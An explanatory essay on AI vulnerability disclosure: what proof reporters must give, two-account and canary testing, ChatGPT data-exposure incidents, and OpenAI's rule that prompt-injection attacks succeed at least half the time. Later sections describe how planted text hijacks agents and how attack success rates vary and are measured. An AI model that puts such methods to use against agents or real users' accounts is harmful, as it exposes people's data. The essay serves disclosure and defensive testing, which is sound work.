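# Proof and permission in AI vulnerability disclosure: what a reporter must demonstrate, and when testing may touch other people's accounts

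## How flaws are reported and what counts as proof

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. The reporter, the person or team that finds and reports the flaw, must give the company's staff enough evidence to see the flaw for themselves, and must leave other people's accounts alone while gathering it. For most flaws, a reporter can easily do both. The two obligations conflict when the flaw gives one account access to another, because the most direct evidence is then somebody else's data. Makers of AI products adopted the practice from ordinary software and face the same conflict. Both obligations were already at issue in a 2013 dispute between Facebook and a Palestinian security researcher.

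### Khalil Shreateh's report to Facebook

Stern (2013) reported for ABC News, in *Researcher Hacks Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook Timeline to Report Bug*, that Khalil Shreateh had found a way to post on any Facebook user's timeline. He tested it by posting a video link on the page of Sarah Goodin, who had gone to college with Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. He then sent Facebook the address of the post and a screenshot. The employee who opened the link could not see the post because he or she was not one of Goodin's Facebook friends, according to Rappler, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Security staff could perhaps have overridden her privacy settings to look, but apparently nobody did. Facebook replied, "I am sorry this is not a bug," according to NDTV. Facebook dismissed two reports because staff could not reproduce the problem, according to Dark Reading's *Facebook Slaps Researcher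 Who Hacked Zuckerberg's Wall*.

Shreateh then used the flaw on Zuckerberg's page, with an apology for the intrusion. Within minutes, a Facebook security engineer asked him for details. The company disabled his account while it investigated, then restored it and acknowledged the bug. It refused to pay him the reward, which normally started at $500 for a serious flaw.

Facebook gave two reasons, one about evidence and one about permission. The independent security researcher Graham Cluley, in *Facebook admits mistakes, but still won’t pay out to researcher*, quoted a statement by Joe Sullivan, then Facebook's chief security officer. Sullivan admitted that the team had communicated badly, but said that Shreateh's first messages lacked the detail staff needed to replicate the problem, so they looked like "yet another misrouted user report". He conceded nothing on permission, saying that Shreateh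 could have confirmed the bug with one of the test accounts that Facebook offered. In AFP's *No reward for hacking Zuckerberg Facebook page* (2013), the engineer Matt Jones described hundreds of reports arriving every day, many of them "nonsense or misguided", but he thought the use of real people's accounts was the more important issue.

Facebook's rejection explains why Shreateh posted on Zuckerberg's page, and much of the sympathy for him rests on the idea that it drove him to act. But he had already posted on Goodin's page before Facebook rejected anything. If he had posted from one test account to another instead, he would have troubled nobody, and a reviewer could presumably have opened the receiving account and seen the post, which the reviewer of the Goodin link could not do.

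It is harder to say whether Facebook should have paid Shreateh anyway. Cluley, in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Facebook page hacked by peeved security researcher*, worried that a reward would encourage others to try their exploits on innocent users. But withholding the money did not remove the other incentive to do so, which was getting Facebook's attention. Facebook had dismissed Shreateh's two private reports, but an engineer responded within minutes of his public intrusion.

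### The steps and the people involved

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, mediates disclosures. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* distinguishes the finder, who discovers a flaw, from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though one person often does both. The vendor makes or maintains the product, the deployer must install the fix, and a coordinator helps the others work together. The vendor of a hosted AI service usually runs the software too, so customers have little or nothing to install.

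The second edition of ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish remedies (ISO, 2018). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they should investigate and fix flaws in between. Adoption is voluntary. Because the requirements apply to vendors, a reporter who wants to know how far testing may go has to rely chiefly on the vendor's own policy and the law.

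CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the companion standard into a sequence that starts with discovery. CERT/CC's *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process* lists four options for the finder after discovery: keep quiet, tell the vendor, tell a coordinator, or publish at once. CERT/CC advises against silence because someone else may find and exploit the flaw, and against immediate publication because attackers may use it before a fix exists. It usually recommends trying the vendor first.

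*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a joint guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies suggest that vendors respond to private flaw reports within a fixed period, such as two to three business days, and keep them out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook or undervalue them. Facebook had the reverse problem. Its security team was receiving messages from ordinary users, and Shreateh's report looked like one of them.

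Triage is the first review of a report. The reviewer asks whether the report is in scope (about a system and a kind of flaw that the vendor's rules cover), whether it is credible and valid, and how urgent it is. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* advises presuming at first that a report is credible, because wasting some work on a bad report does less harm than rejecting a good one. That reasoning comes from a coordinator, and wasted work is a bigger problem for a company that receives hundreds of reports a day. The core of the review is reproduction, in which an analyst follows the reporter's steps to see whether the same thing happens. If it does not, CERT/CC wants the analyst to write back promptly and say exactly what they tried, so that the reporter can correct the attempt. A one-line reply that this is not a bug doesn't give the reporter enough information to do that. If Facebook had told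 Shreateh that its reviewer got an error message on opening the link, he could have explained why.

A reporter who makes no progress with the first person to read a report can escalate it to the security team, an outside coordinator or the public. CERT/CC suggests turning to a coordinator after about two weeks without a reply, or when a flaw affects several vendors, the reporter wants to stay anonymous, or the reporter and vendor are in dispute. Shreateh could therefore still have gone to a coordinator without involving anyone's page.

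Once the vendor accepts the flaw, it develops and tests a fix. The 2026 guide recommends letting the reporter check the fix and looking for similar flaws. Publication follows, ideally on a date the vendor and reporter have agreed on. Until then, both observe an embargo, keeping the flaw secret to protect users while the vendor fixes it. A longer embargo is not always safer, because an attacker may discover the flaw independently.

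### Paid and unpaid programmes

Facebook ran a bug bounty, a reporting programme that pays for valid findings. An unpaid disclosure programme offers only a place to send reports and permission to test within stated limits. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) ordered US federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy of this kind but did not require bounties. Each agency had to name the systems in scope and the kinds of testing allowed, accept anonymous reports, and promise not to pursue legal action against people who tried in good faith to follow the policy, which lawyers call a safe harbour. It also had to let the general public take part, whereas a company may limit its bounty to researchers it selects.

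CISA noted that paying for reports attracts people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but may also attract more low-quality reports. Payment also gives a company another way to respond when a reporter breaks its rules. Facebook could accept Shreateh's finding but withhold the $500 because it objected to his method. An organisation that pays nobody can only overlook the breach or treat the testing as unauthorised, meaning that nobody entitled to permit it had done so. That is a much more serious thing to tell someone who was trying to help.

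### What a proof of concept has to show

A proof of concept is a demonstration that a flaw is real, with steps that let someone else repeat it. CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* asks for it in the form of code or written instructions. The rest of the report should give:

- the exact product version;
- how the reporter came across the flaw, and with what tools;
- what an attacker could do with it, and in what circumstances;
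- any deadline, such as a conference talk;
- ideally, a suggested fix.

Screenshots and videos can support the written account, but CERT/CC does not accept them in place of it. Shreateh's messages included the result of an attack but left out the method.

A reporter can use a proof of concept to support one of three claims. The weakest is that the flaw exists, meaning that the system does something its own rules forbid. A stronger claim is that the flaw crosses an account boundary, so that one person can read or change what belongs to another. The strongest is that the flaw causes serious harm because it reaches many people, sensitive data, or an account with unusual privileges.

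For an access-control flaw, proving that the flaw exists is nearly the same as proving that it crosses between accounts. The system checks that a user is logged in but not that the requested data is theirs. For example, a clinic's website might ask every patient for a password and then show any logged-in patient whichever record they request. Nobody can demonstrate that without requesting a record that belongs to a different account, so the question becomes whose account it is. Proving harm is a separate matter. Shreateh's post on Goodin's page had already shown that the flaw existed and crossed between accounts. The post on Zuckerberg's page demonstrated the same flaw on a more famous victim and changed how fast Facebook responded.

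CERT/CC similarly tells analysts to judge whether a vulnerability is real separately from the reporter's claims about its impact. A report can be right about the flaw and wrong about the consequences. The joint guide of 2026 applies the same distinction to testing and advises vendors to restrict exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm that the vulnerability is present. A minimal proof shows only that the vulnerability is present.

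Reporters have reasons to do more than show that a flaw exists. In 2020, CISA described bounties as paying for findings that are "valid and impactful", so a reporter who has shown only that a flaw exists may fear a small reward or none. CERT/CC also counts it against a report if the writer exaggerates the impact or makes extraordinary claims without evidence to match. A careful reporter can meet both demands without involving a real victim. For example, they can show a record they were able to open in their own second account and explain why the same request should work on any other account. CERT/CC asks for a description of the impact and an attack scenario, and neither requires a real victim. However, a tired reviewer may not follow the argument closely enough to be persuaded.

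### Testing with two accounts

The standard way to show that one account can reach another's data without touching other people's accounts is for the reporter to open two accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim. The reporter makes sure that the accounts have no connection, such as a friendship, a common workspace or a public link, and places a canary, a random string that exists nowhere else, in the victim account. The reporter then logs in as the attacker in a separate browser session, to avoid interference from a leftover login, and tries to reach the victim's data. If the canary appears, data has crossed between the accounts. For a flaw that changes data instead of revealing it, the attacker account writes the string and the reporter looks for it in the victim account. Recording the time of each request helps the vendor find the test in its own logs.

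This method also suits activities that vendors commonly forbid, such as the joint guide's examples of copying, editing or deleting data. A flaw like Shreateh's, which lets a stranger write on someone's page, is hard to demonstrate without writing something. When the page belongs to the reporter, the edit harms no one, though a strict policy may still need to allow it explicitly.

Testing with two accounts can show that the flaw exists and that it works between accounts like those two. It provides little evidence of scale, because the reporter has accessed only one account through the flaw and cannot tell whether the same request would work on a hundred accounts or on every customer's. The result may not apply to older accounts, which can sit in a different database or have settings that the company has since changed for new customers. The test also cannot show what an employee's account would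 expose, because an outsider cannot register one, and staff accounts often have tools and data that customers never see.

A vendor may even doubt that test accounts behave like real ones. Ehraz Ahmed, a security researcher, claimed in 2013 to have found a way to delete any Facebook account. According to Ahmed, whose version The Hacker News (2013) relayed, Facebook rejected the report, saying the bug worked only on test accounts, but Ahmed insisted that it had deleted a friend's real account. This is only Ahmed's side of the story, and nothing confirms it. Still, a vendor could raise this objection, and a reporter who has used only test accounts could not answer it by experiment without touching a real account, which requires at least the owner's consent.

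The vendor can answer it, though. Its engineers can read the code that controls access, search the logs for earlier misuse, and count the affected accounts. This takes some staff time, whereas the reporter would have to trespass to find out. It is therefore sensible for the reporter to use two accounts they own to prove that one can access the other, state what remains unknown, and let the company measure the extent of the flaw. This works only if someone at the company does so, and much of the pressure to go further comes from reporters who believe that nobody will.

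### What AI changes

AI products have access-control flaws like any other online service. They also have weaknesses of their own, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are easy to confuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. It normally happens inside the user's own conversation, so a reporter can demonstrate it without touching anyone else's account. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker and the person whose system is affected are usually different people, so it matters whose account a reporter uses for testing, as it does with access-control flaws.

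Reproduction becomes less certain because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single attempt can neither refute a report nor show that the behaviour is dependable. The useful evidence is a reproduction rate, the share of attempts in which the behaviour occurs, together with the test conditions. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name, or left the rest to an open text box. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest 7.

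Models also invent plausible data. A chatbot that prints a stranger's name, address and order number may have leaked a customer's record or made one up. Looking up the stranger to check would intrude on their privacy. A canary is a better test. A canary made of 20 random lower-case letters and digits has about 10³¹ possible values, so a model that prints it has not guessed it. The reporter must never type the string into the attacker's account, since the model could then repeat it from there.

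If an image generator produces sexual images of children, keeping an example or submitting it as evidence can be a crime, whatever the reporter's purpose. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems gave any guidance on this. Their own form starts with a question about such material and directs anyone reporting it to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through other software, can let a single flaw affect several services. If a user has connected an agent to a mailbox, a document store and a calendar, an instruction injected through one email could affect all three. The two-account method still works if the reporter owns the sending account, the agent and every service connected to it, with a different canary in each. Permission is harder to get because the connected services often belong to other companies.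 A developer can authorise tests of its own agent, but not of the mail provider the agent logs in to.

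## When ChatGPT seemed to show other people's conversations, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 and again in January 2024, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT found conversations in their history that they had never had. OpenAI traced the 2023 episode to a fault in its own servers and blamed the 2024 one on a stolen login, a difference nobody could have seen from the screenshots.

### The caching fault of March 2023

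ChatGPT lists a user's past conversations by title in a panel beside the chat. On 20 March 2023, some of those lists showed titles from other users' conversations. OpenAI took the service offline. In an incident report published that week, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the company said that the first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in someone else's history if both users were active around the same time.

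OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers reached Redis through a shared pool of connections. Normally a server sent a request, read the reply and returned the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the server read it as the reply to the next request. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and the user got an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the user saw somebody else's information with no sign of an error. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI inadvertently made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave each connection a small probability of returning bad data.

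Between then and 10 a.m., the same bug may have exposed the payment details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. A subscriber who opened the subscription page could have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. OpenAI said that the details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during those nine hours may have been visible. It believed that the number whose details anyone actually saw was extremely low. It gave no figure for the chat titles, and it could not rule out that the bug had exposed a few subscribers' payment details before 20 March.

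OpenAI responded with steps that no customer could have taken from outside the company. It combined several sources of its own data to identify the affected subscribers, searched its logs to check that messages were available only to the right users, and added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user requesting it.

### The compromised account of January 2024

In the second episode, a user noticed extra conversations in his ChatGPT history after asking an unrelated question, and he sent screenshots to the technology site Ars Technica. According to Android Authority's summary of the story, *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (2024), one set of chats came from someone troubleshooting a support system for a pharmacy's prescription portal and included a store number and login credentials. Another gave details of an unpublished research proposal.

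Later that day OpenAI sent Android Authority a statement calling Ars Technica's report inaccurate. It said someone had obtained the user's login details and used his account, producing the unfamiliar conversations. Ars Technica added the explanation to its story. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT leaks personal data* includes OpenAI's comment to Ars Technica that the activity resembled cases in which someone adds accounts to a "pool" that outsiders use for free access. The conversations came from Sri Lanka, and their timing matched logins from there.

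The location alone proves little, because conversations leaked from a customer in Sri Lanka would also have come from there. The logins are better evidence, because a leak from another account would not leave foreign logins on this one. A pooled account would also explain why the conversations covered such different subjects. But the user doubted that anyone had broken into his account, and he could not check. Ars Technica pointed out that ChatGPT offered neither a list of recent logins nor two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. OpenAI's explanation is probably right, but outsiders cannot verify it.

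Even if it is right, he may well have been reading strangers' real data. In that case, ChatGPT was correctly showing him his own account's history, but other people had been typing into the account. The fix was to secure the account, and OpenAI had no flaw to repair that exposed one account's data to another.

A user in his position today may have more evidence, because customers who turn on the setting described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* can review their active sessions and end them individually. They should copy the list before changing their password, since OpenAI logs out every session within 30 minutes of a password change.

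### What a screenshot cannot settle

A third explanation for a stranger's data on the screen is that the model made it up. Outlook Business' *Data Breach At ChatGPT?*, apparently written during the March 2023 episode and before OpenAI had commented, left open whether there had been a breach or ChatGPT was inventing conversations. Invention is unlikely in a history panel, because the software fetches that list from storage, but much more plausible when the data appears inside a reply, which the model generates.

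A screenshot records what was on one screen, and all three explanations can put the same words there. The company's records can usually separate them:

| Record | Leak from another account | Compromised account | Invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Often near a server fault or similar complaints | During a login the user does not recognise | During the user's own session |
| Account holding the original text | A stranger's | The user's own | None, apart from the model's reply |
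| Login history | Nothing unusual | Unfamiliar devices or places | Nothing unusual |

The reporter can give the time (with the time zone), the account and the conversation identifier, the string of characters in the conversation's web address. The company's staff can then find the conversation and see who created it. They may still have to consider a fourth source, the model's training data, because models sometimes repeat real passages from it word for word. The text would then be genuine even though no other customer's account had leaked.

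Researchers at hCaptcha, which competes with Google in bot detection, ran into this problem with Google's Gemini models. *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) describes how they deliberately triggered an error and got back what looked like another user's prompt, a long programming notebook for analysing film reviews. They had sent nothing about programming, so the model had no obvious cue to invent one. They also searched the web for the notebook's distinctive parts and found no identical text, which made memorised training data a less likely source but did not rule it out.

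Some details in the notebook suggested that the model had invented it. The code imported a component from a software module that does not exist. The notebook also showed the dimensions of a table that would have needed about 47 gigabytes of memory, but an out-of-memory error appeared only later. Real notebooks can contain such contradictions too, because people edit the code after running it. Google could not reproduce the behaviour and eventually concluded that it might be a hallucination, the usual term for plausible text that a model invents. hCaptcha accepted that this was possible and noted that Google could probably settle this by checking whether any customer had ever sent that text, since a vendor is likely to store either prompts or hashes of them (short fingerprints computed from the text).

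Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, described receiving what looked like a stranger's health records during ordinary use of ChatGPT. He reported it through Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies. The reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed again. OpenAI later reopened the case after a wider internal review confirmed a technical fault that occurred "only in narrow conditions". The company rated the fault critical, fixed it and paid $2,000.

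That still leaves the patient's existence unproven. Uzonyi says in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic, but in his own chronology he records that it did not. The payment shows that he had found a real fault, but not that the records were real. He argues that staff should check such a report against internal records before closing it, particularly when the data is specific and consistent. The case for checking is persuasive, because repeating the prompt cannot establish whether a patient exists. Specific detail is weaker evidence than he suggests, since models easily invent it, but treating it as a reason to check takes the vendor little effort.

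Google's rules made the same distinction. In criteria published in October 2023, Google accepted attacks that extracted sensitive, non-public training data into its bug bounty, but excluded hallucinations in a user's own session and sent them to a separate channel. A year later, Google admitted in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that its staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording.

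In October 2025 Google started an AI bug bounty programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, told users to report content problems through the feedback tool inside each product, which captures the model version and the user's context. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations among the content problems that earn no reward. Leaks of sensitive data do qualify, for up to $15,000 according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Someone who sees a stranger's address in a reply therefore has to choose a channel before anyone knows whether the address was leaked or hallucinated. The security channel is the safer choice, because a mistaken report only takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a real leak could go unrecognised among complaints about wrong answers.

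### The canary test

A reporter who suspects a leak between accounts can remove most of this doubt by planting a canary and using the two-account method. Each of the canary's 20 characters is one of 36 letters and digits, so the string has 36²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³¹ possible values, or about 103 bits of randomness.

If the model wrote a billion replies of 10,000 characters each, the canary could begin at no more than 10¹³ places. The chance of its appearing by luck is therefore at most 10¹³ divided by 1.3 × 10³¹, which is less than one in a quintillion (10¹⁸). This holds whatever the model tends to write, because the string was chosen at random and without the model. The reporter should use a random generator rather than ask a chatbot to make up the string, since a model that has produced it once may do so again.

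A match rules out invention. It does not show how the string travelled, and a pasting mistake or a leftover login could have carried it across. Control runs test for such mistakes:

- Before planting the canary, the reporter runs the same prompts from the attacker account. The string should not appear.
- The reporter generates a second string, keeps it in the same notes and plants it nowhere. If that one turns up, the reporter's own equipment or procedure is at fault.
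- The reporter checks that the victim account can retrieve its own canary. If it cannot, a failure to find the string from the attacker account means nothing.

The position of the canary also matters. In March 2023 strangers could see conversation titles and perhaps a first message, so a string in the tenth message would have stayed hidden even if that conversation's title had leaked. A careful tester would put a different canary in the title, the first message and a later message.

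Failing to find the canary is much weaker evidence than finding it. Google's reviewers described cases where they could not tell whether a report was wrong or the fault appeared only about once in a hundred tries. If a leak occurs in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of missing it 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes 299 attempts to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions at the time, so a thousand tests on 19 March 2023 would have been little evidence of what would happen the following morning.

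Repeated attempts would have been a poor way to investigate the March fault anyway, because nobody could choose whose data came back. If a million people had been active and each leaked reply had been equally likely to belong to any of them, only about one in a million would have contained the reporter's own canary, and every other one would have exposed a stranger's data.

The test is much better suited to flaws that an attacker can direct at a chosen account. In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs reported a ChatGPT flaw that exposed the private chats of a logged-in user who opened a shared link. They could send the link to themselves and tested only on their own accounts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання*. OpenAI confirmed the flaw three days after their report, fixed it five days later and paid them $5,000.

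### Coming across a stranger's data by accident

People who come across a stranger's data by accident have not planned a test and have no canary. They should stop as soon as they realise that the data may be someone else's, and should not open the other conversations or repeat the prompt to see what else appears. They should note the time, the account, the conversation identifier and the kind of data (such as "a medical record"), and report it privately to the company. They usually don't need to copy the data itself. If the conversation is still in the finder's account, the company's staff can read it there. If it has vanished, a short fragment without names may be enough for them to search the logs.

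Looking up a person whose details appear in a chatbot's output does more harm than good. If the data is real, a search spreads it further, and an unexpected call about someone's medical history could be distressing. If the model invented it, the finder may alarm a person who happens to have the same name. Even a successful search may prove only that the person exists, since the details could have come from a public page in the training data. Trying the pharmacy credentials from January 2024 would have shown whether they worked, but would also have meant entering the pharmacy's system without permission. The company that runs the chatbot can check its own records and, if there was a leak, notify the people affected, as OpenAI did in 2023.

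Sometimes people receive leaked data without using the chatbot. Jacobs reported in *A ChatGPT glitch just leaked private prompts into Google Search Console* that website owners found strangers' ChatGPT prompts in Search Console in September 2025. The tool shows owners which searches lead people to their sites. OpenAI blamed a routing glitch that had affected a small number of searches. An owner could have tested for the fault by typing a canary into ChatGPT and watching for it in their own reports, without involving the people who wrote the other prompts.

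Finders who go public have to decide how much to show. In June 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of receiving answers meant for other customers. Anthropic had recorded only "elevated errors" and had not confirmed any exposure. Simon Wijckmans described the complaints in cside's *AI API security* (2026) but refused to reproduce the screenshots because they contained another customer's prompt and output. Uzonyi likewise described the medical data only by category. hCaptcha quoted its suspicious notebook at length, including a file path with what looks like a person's first name. The name belongs to nobody if Google was right, but hCaptcha could not tell whether it was real when it published it.

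## OpenAI's rule that an attack must work at least half the time

The reviewer who first closed Uzonyi's report about the health records could not reproduce the fault. For one kind of AI flaw, in which planted text hijacks an agent, OpenAI requires the reporter to show that the attack works at least half the time.

### What the Safety Bug Bounty covers

The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March pays for reports of ways to abuse its products, including some that would not count as security vulnerabilities. A prompt injection report qualifies if an attacker's text can "reliably hijack" a victim's agent and make it leak the user's sensitive information or do something harmful. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time", a threshold that the announcement applies only to prompt injection. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents doing forbidden things on its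 own website at scale, and of other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to bypass its account controls, such as evading a ban.

Flaws that give users access to data or features beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs private programmes for some of them. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its private programme on biological risks ongoing. It also doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge to $50,000.

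The top payment in the Safety Bug Bounty is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a reporter needs a severe, consistently reproducible issue and clear steps for dealing with it. OpenAI has discretion over the amount.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a softer standard from the programme's rules. OpenAI asks for issues to be "consistently reproducible" but says it will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher must show that the result is not a fluke. The two standards are consistent if 50% is the normal requirement for prompt injection and high impact can justify an exception. On that reading, a researcher with a high-impact attack that works 20% of the time should still submit it, though one who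 had read only the announcement probably wouldn't.

OpenAI has paid few people so far. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported that Bugcrowd's page showed two rewards, averaging $500, a few days after the launch. The forum post later reported six, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been interpreting its rules narrowly. OpenAI does not publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how many failed because of the 50% rule.

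### Why a developer wants a repeatable attack

OpenAI's announcement did not explain why it chose 50%, but the company has explained why it values repeatable demonstrations in general. When it raised its Security Bug Bounty rewards in November 2026, it said that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates its impact, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reported that researchers who supply one can earn a 15% bonus.

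Engineers look for a cause by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the attack still works. They might move the planted text from an email to a web page, or disconnect one of the agent's tools. If the attack normally succeeds half the time, they can tell from a handful of runs whether a change has stopped it. If it normally succeeds 2% of the time, those runs would probably all fail even without the change, so engineers couldn't tell whether the change had any effect.

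The engineers have the same difficulty when they check a fix. Suppose a fix does nothing and they run the attack ten times. An attack that works 50% of the time would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing all ten times, so ten failures are good evidence that something has changed. An attack that works 2% of the time would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of failing all ten times. The engineers would need 149 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

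An agent can also email the wrong person or delete the wrong file without any attacker, because it misread the request. A reporter who plants some text and then sees such a mistake once may blame the text for an ordinary error.

OpenAI also wants to pay for things it can fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying, "The goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes." An earlier version of its Security Bug Bounty rules excluded model safety issues because they are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly and often need substantial research. The Safety Bug Bounty accepts some of those issues, and the 50% rule presumably helps OpenAI pick out the ones that behave most like ordinary bugs.

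### Why the same attack works once and then fails

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, in a process called sampling. An agent makes thousands of these choices during a task, and a few of them determine whether it follows the planted text. Suppose a hijack takes three steps: the agent treats the text as an instruction, opens the mailbox and sends a message. If the agent takes each step 80% of the time, the attack works 0.8³ of the time, or 51%, which meets OpenAI's 50% threshold. A fourth step with the same probability would lower the rate to 41%, too low to qualify.

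Developers can turn sampling off by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. The software then always picks the most likely token. Even then, a hosted model may give different replies to the same prompt, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server that handles many customers' requests together may add in a different order when it is busier. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

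Other causes change the attack's underlying success rate. The developer may update the model or its safeguards without changing the product's name. An agent with memory may carry information from one run into the next. A live web page may have new comments or advertisements around the planted text.

Small differences in the set-up can decide whether an attack qualifies. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes tests on an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, with the temperature at zero. An agent calls tools, such as a search or a mailbox, one after another, and the experimenters varied which tool's output contained the planted text. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the text was in the first output, 4 when it was in the second, 2 in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. A reporter who tested only the first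 position would have measured 60% and met OpenAI's requirement, even though a victim's agent might not reach the text until its third call, where the attack rarely worked.

The model's settings also affect how often an attack works, and the effect can vary by task. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the new model, compared models with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, thinking cut the success rate of attacks in coding tasks from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in browser tasks from 17.8% to 31.5%. Anthropic's strongest safeguards reduced the 31.5% rate to 0.08%. Someone who tests a model through the programming interface, without the product's safeguards, may therefore measure a very different rate from the finished product's.

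When OpenAI itself reports flaws to other developers, it typically includes the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps or a proof of concept. A report on an agent needs more than that:

- the product, the model version and the settings, including memory, thinking and connected tools;
- the date and time of every run;
- the user's request, and a saved copy of everything the agent read, showing where the planted text was;
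- what the reporter counted as a success;
- the number of runs and successes with the planted text, and the same figures without it.

The reporter should start each run in a new conversation with memory switched off, unless the attack depends on memory. Otherwise one success may cause the next, and 20 runs may provide little more evidence than one. The reporter should also count crashed runs and refusals, since leaving them out would inflate the success rate.

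### What 20 runs can show

OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many times a reporter should run an attack. Suppose a reporter gets 14 successes in 20 runs. The observed rate is 70%, but an attack with a true success rate of 50% would still have a 5.8% chance of succeeding at least 14 times (60,460 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of results). Statisticians call this probability a one-sided p-value, and by convention many of them want it below 5% before they accept a claim. To meet that standard, the reporter would need 15 successes, which give a p-value of 2.1%.

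A range conveys the uncertainty better than a pass-or-fail verdict. For 14 successes in 20, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from 48% to 85%. In the GPT-4o mini experiment, the attack worked 12 times in 20, with a reported interval of 38.7% to 78.1%, so its true rate may well be below 50%.

It would be unreasonable, however, for OpenAI to insist on 15 successes in 20. An attack that works 60% of the time meets the rule, but it would produce 15 or more successes only about one time in eight. With 100 runs, 59 successes are enough to establish a rate above half, and the same attack would reach that number about 62% of the time. It is more sensible to read the rule as requiring an observed rate of at least 50% over a fair number of runs. Even then, a reviewer who repeats an attack with a true rate of exactly 50% will see fewer than 10 successes in 20 about 41% of the time, and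 should not close a report for that reason alone.

Rarer attacks need control runs, in which the agent does the same task with the planted text removed. Suppose the bad behaviour occurs in 5 of 100 attack runs and in none of 100 control runs. If the text made no difference, the five bad runs could have fallen anywhere among the 200. The chance that all five would fall among the attack runs is

(100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) × (97/197) × (96/196) ≈ 0.03.

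An attack with a measured success rate of only 5% can pass the usual test for statistical significance. With four successes instead of five, it would narrowly fail, because the probability of getting such a result by chance would be 6%, above the usual 5% cutoff. The reporter should alternate attack runs with control runs so that an unannounced update during testing affects both equally.

A canary can also prove, with far fewer runs, that the planted text influenced the agent. If the text tells the agent to put a canary in the subject line of an email, a single email with that subject is enough. The GPT-4o mini experiment used a similar check, counting a success only when the attacker's chosen target appeared in one of the agent's actions. The target never appeared in the 20 control runs. But one success shows only that the attack can work, and the reporter still has to run it many times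 to find out how often it does.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate. If an attack works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

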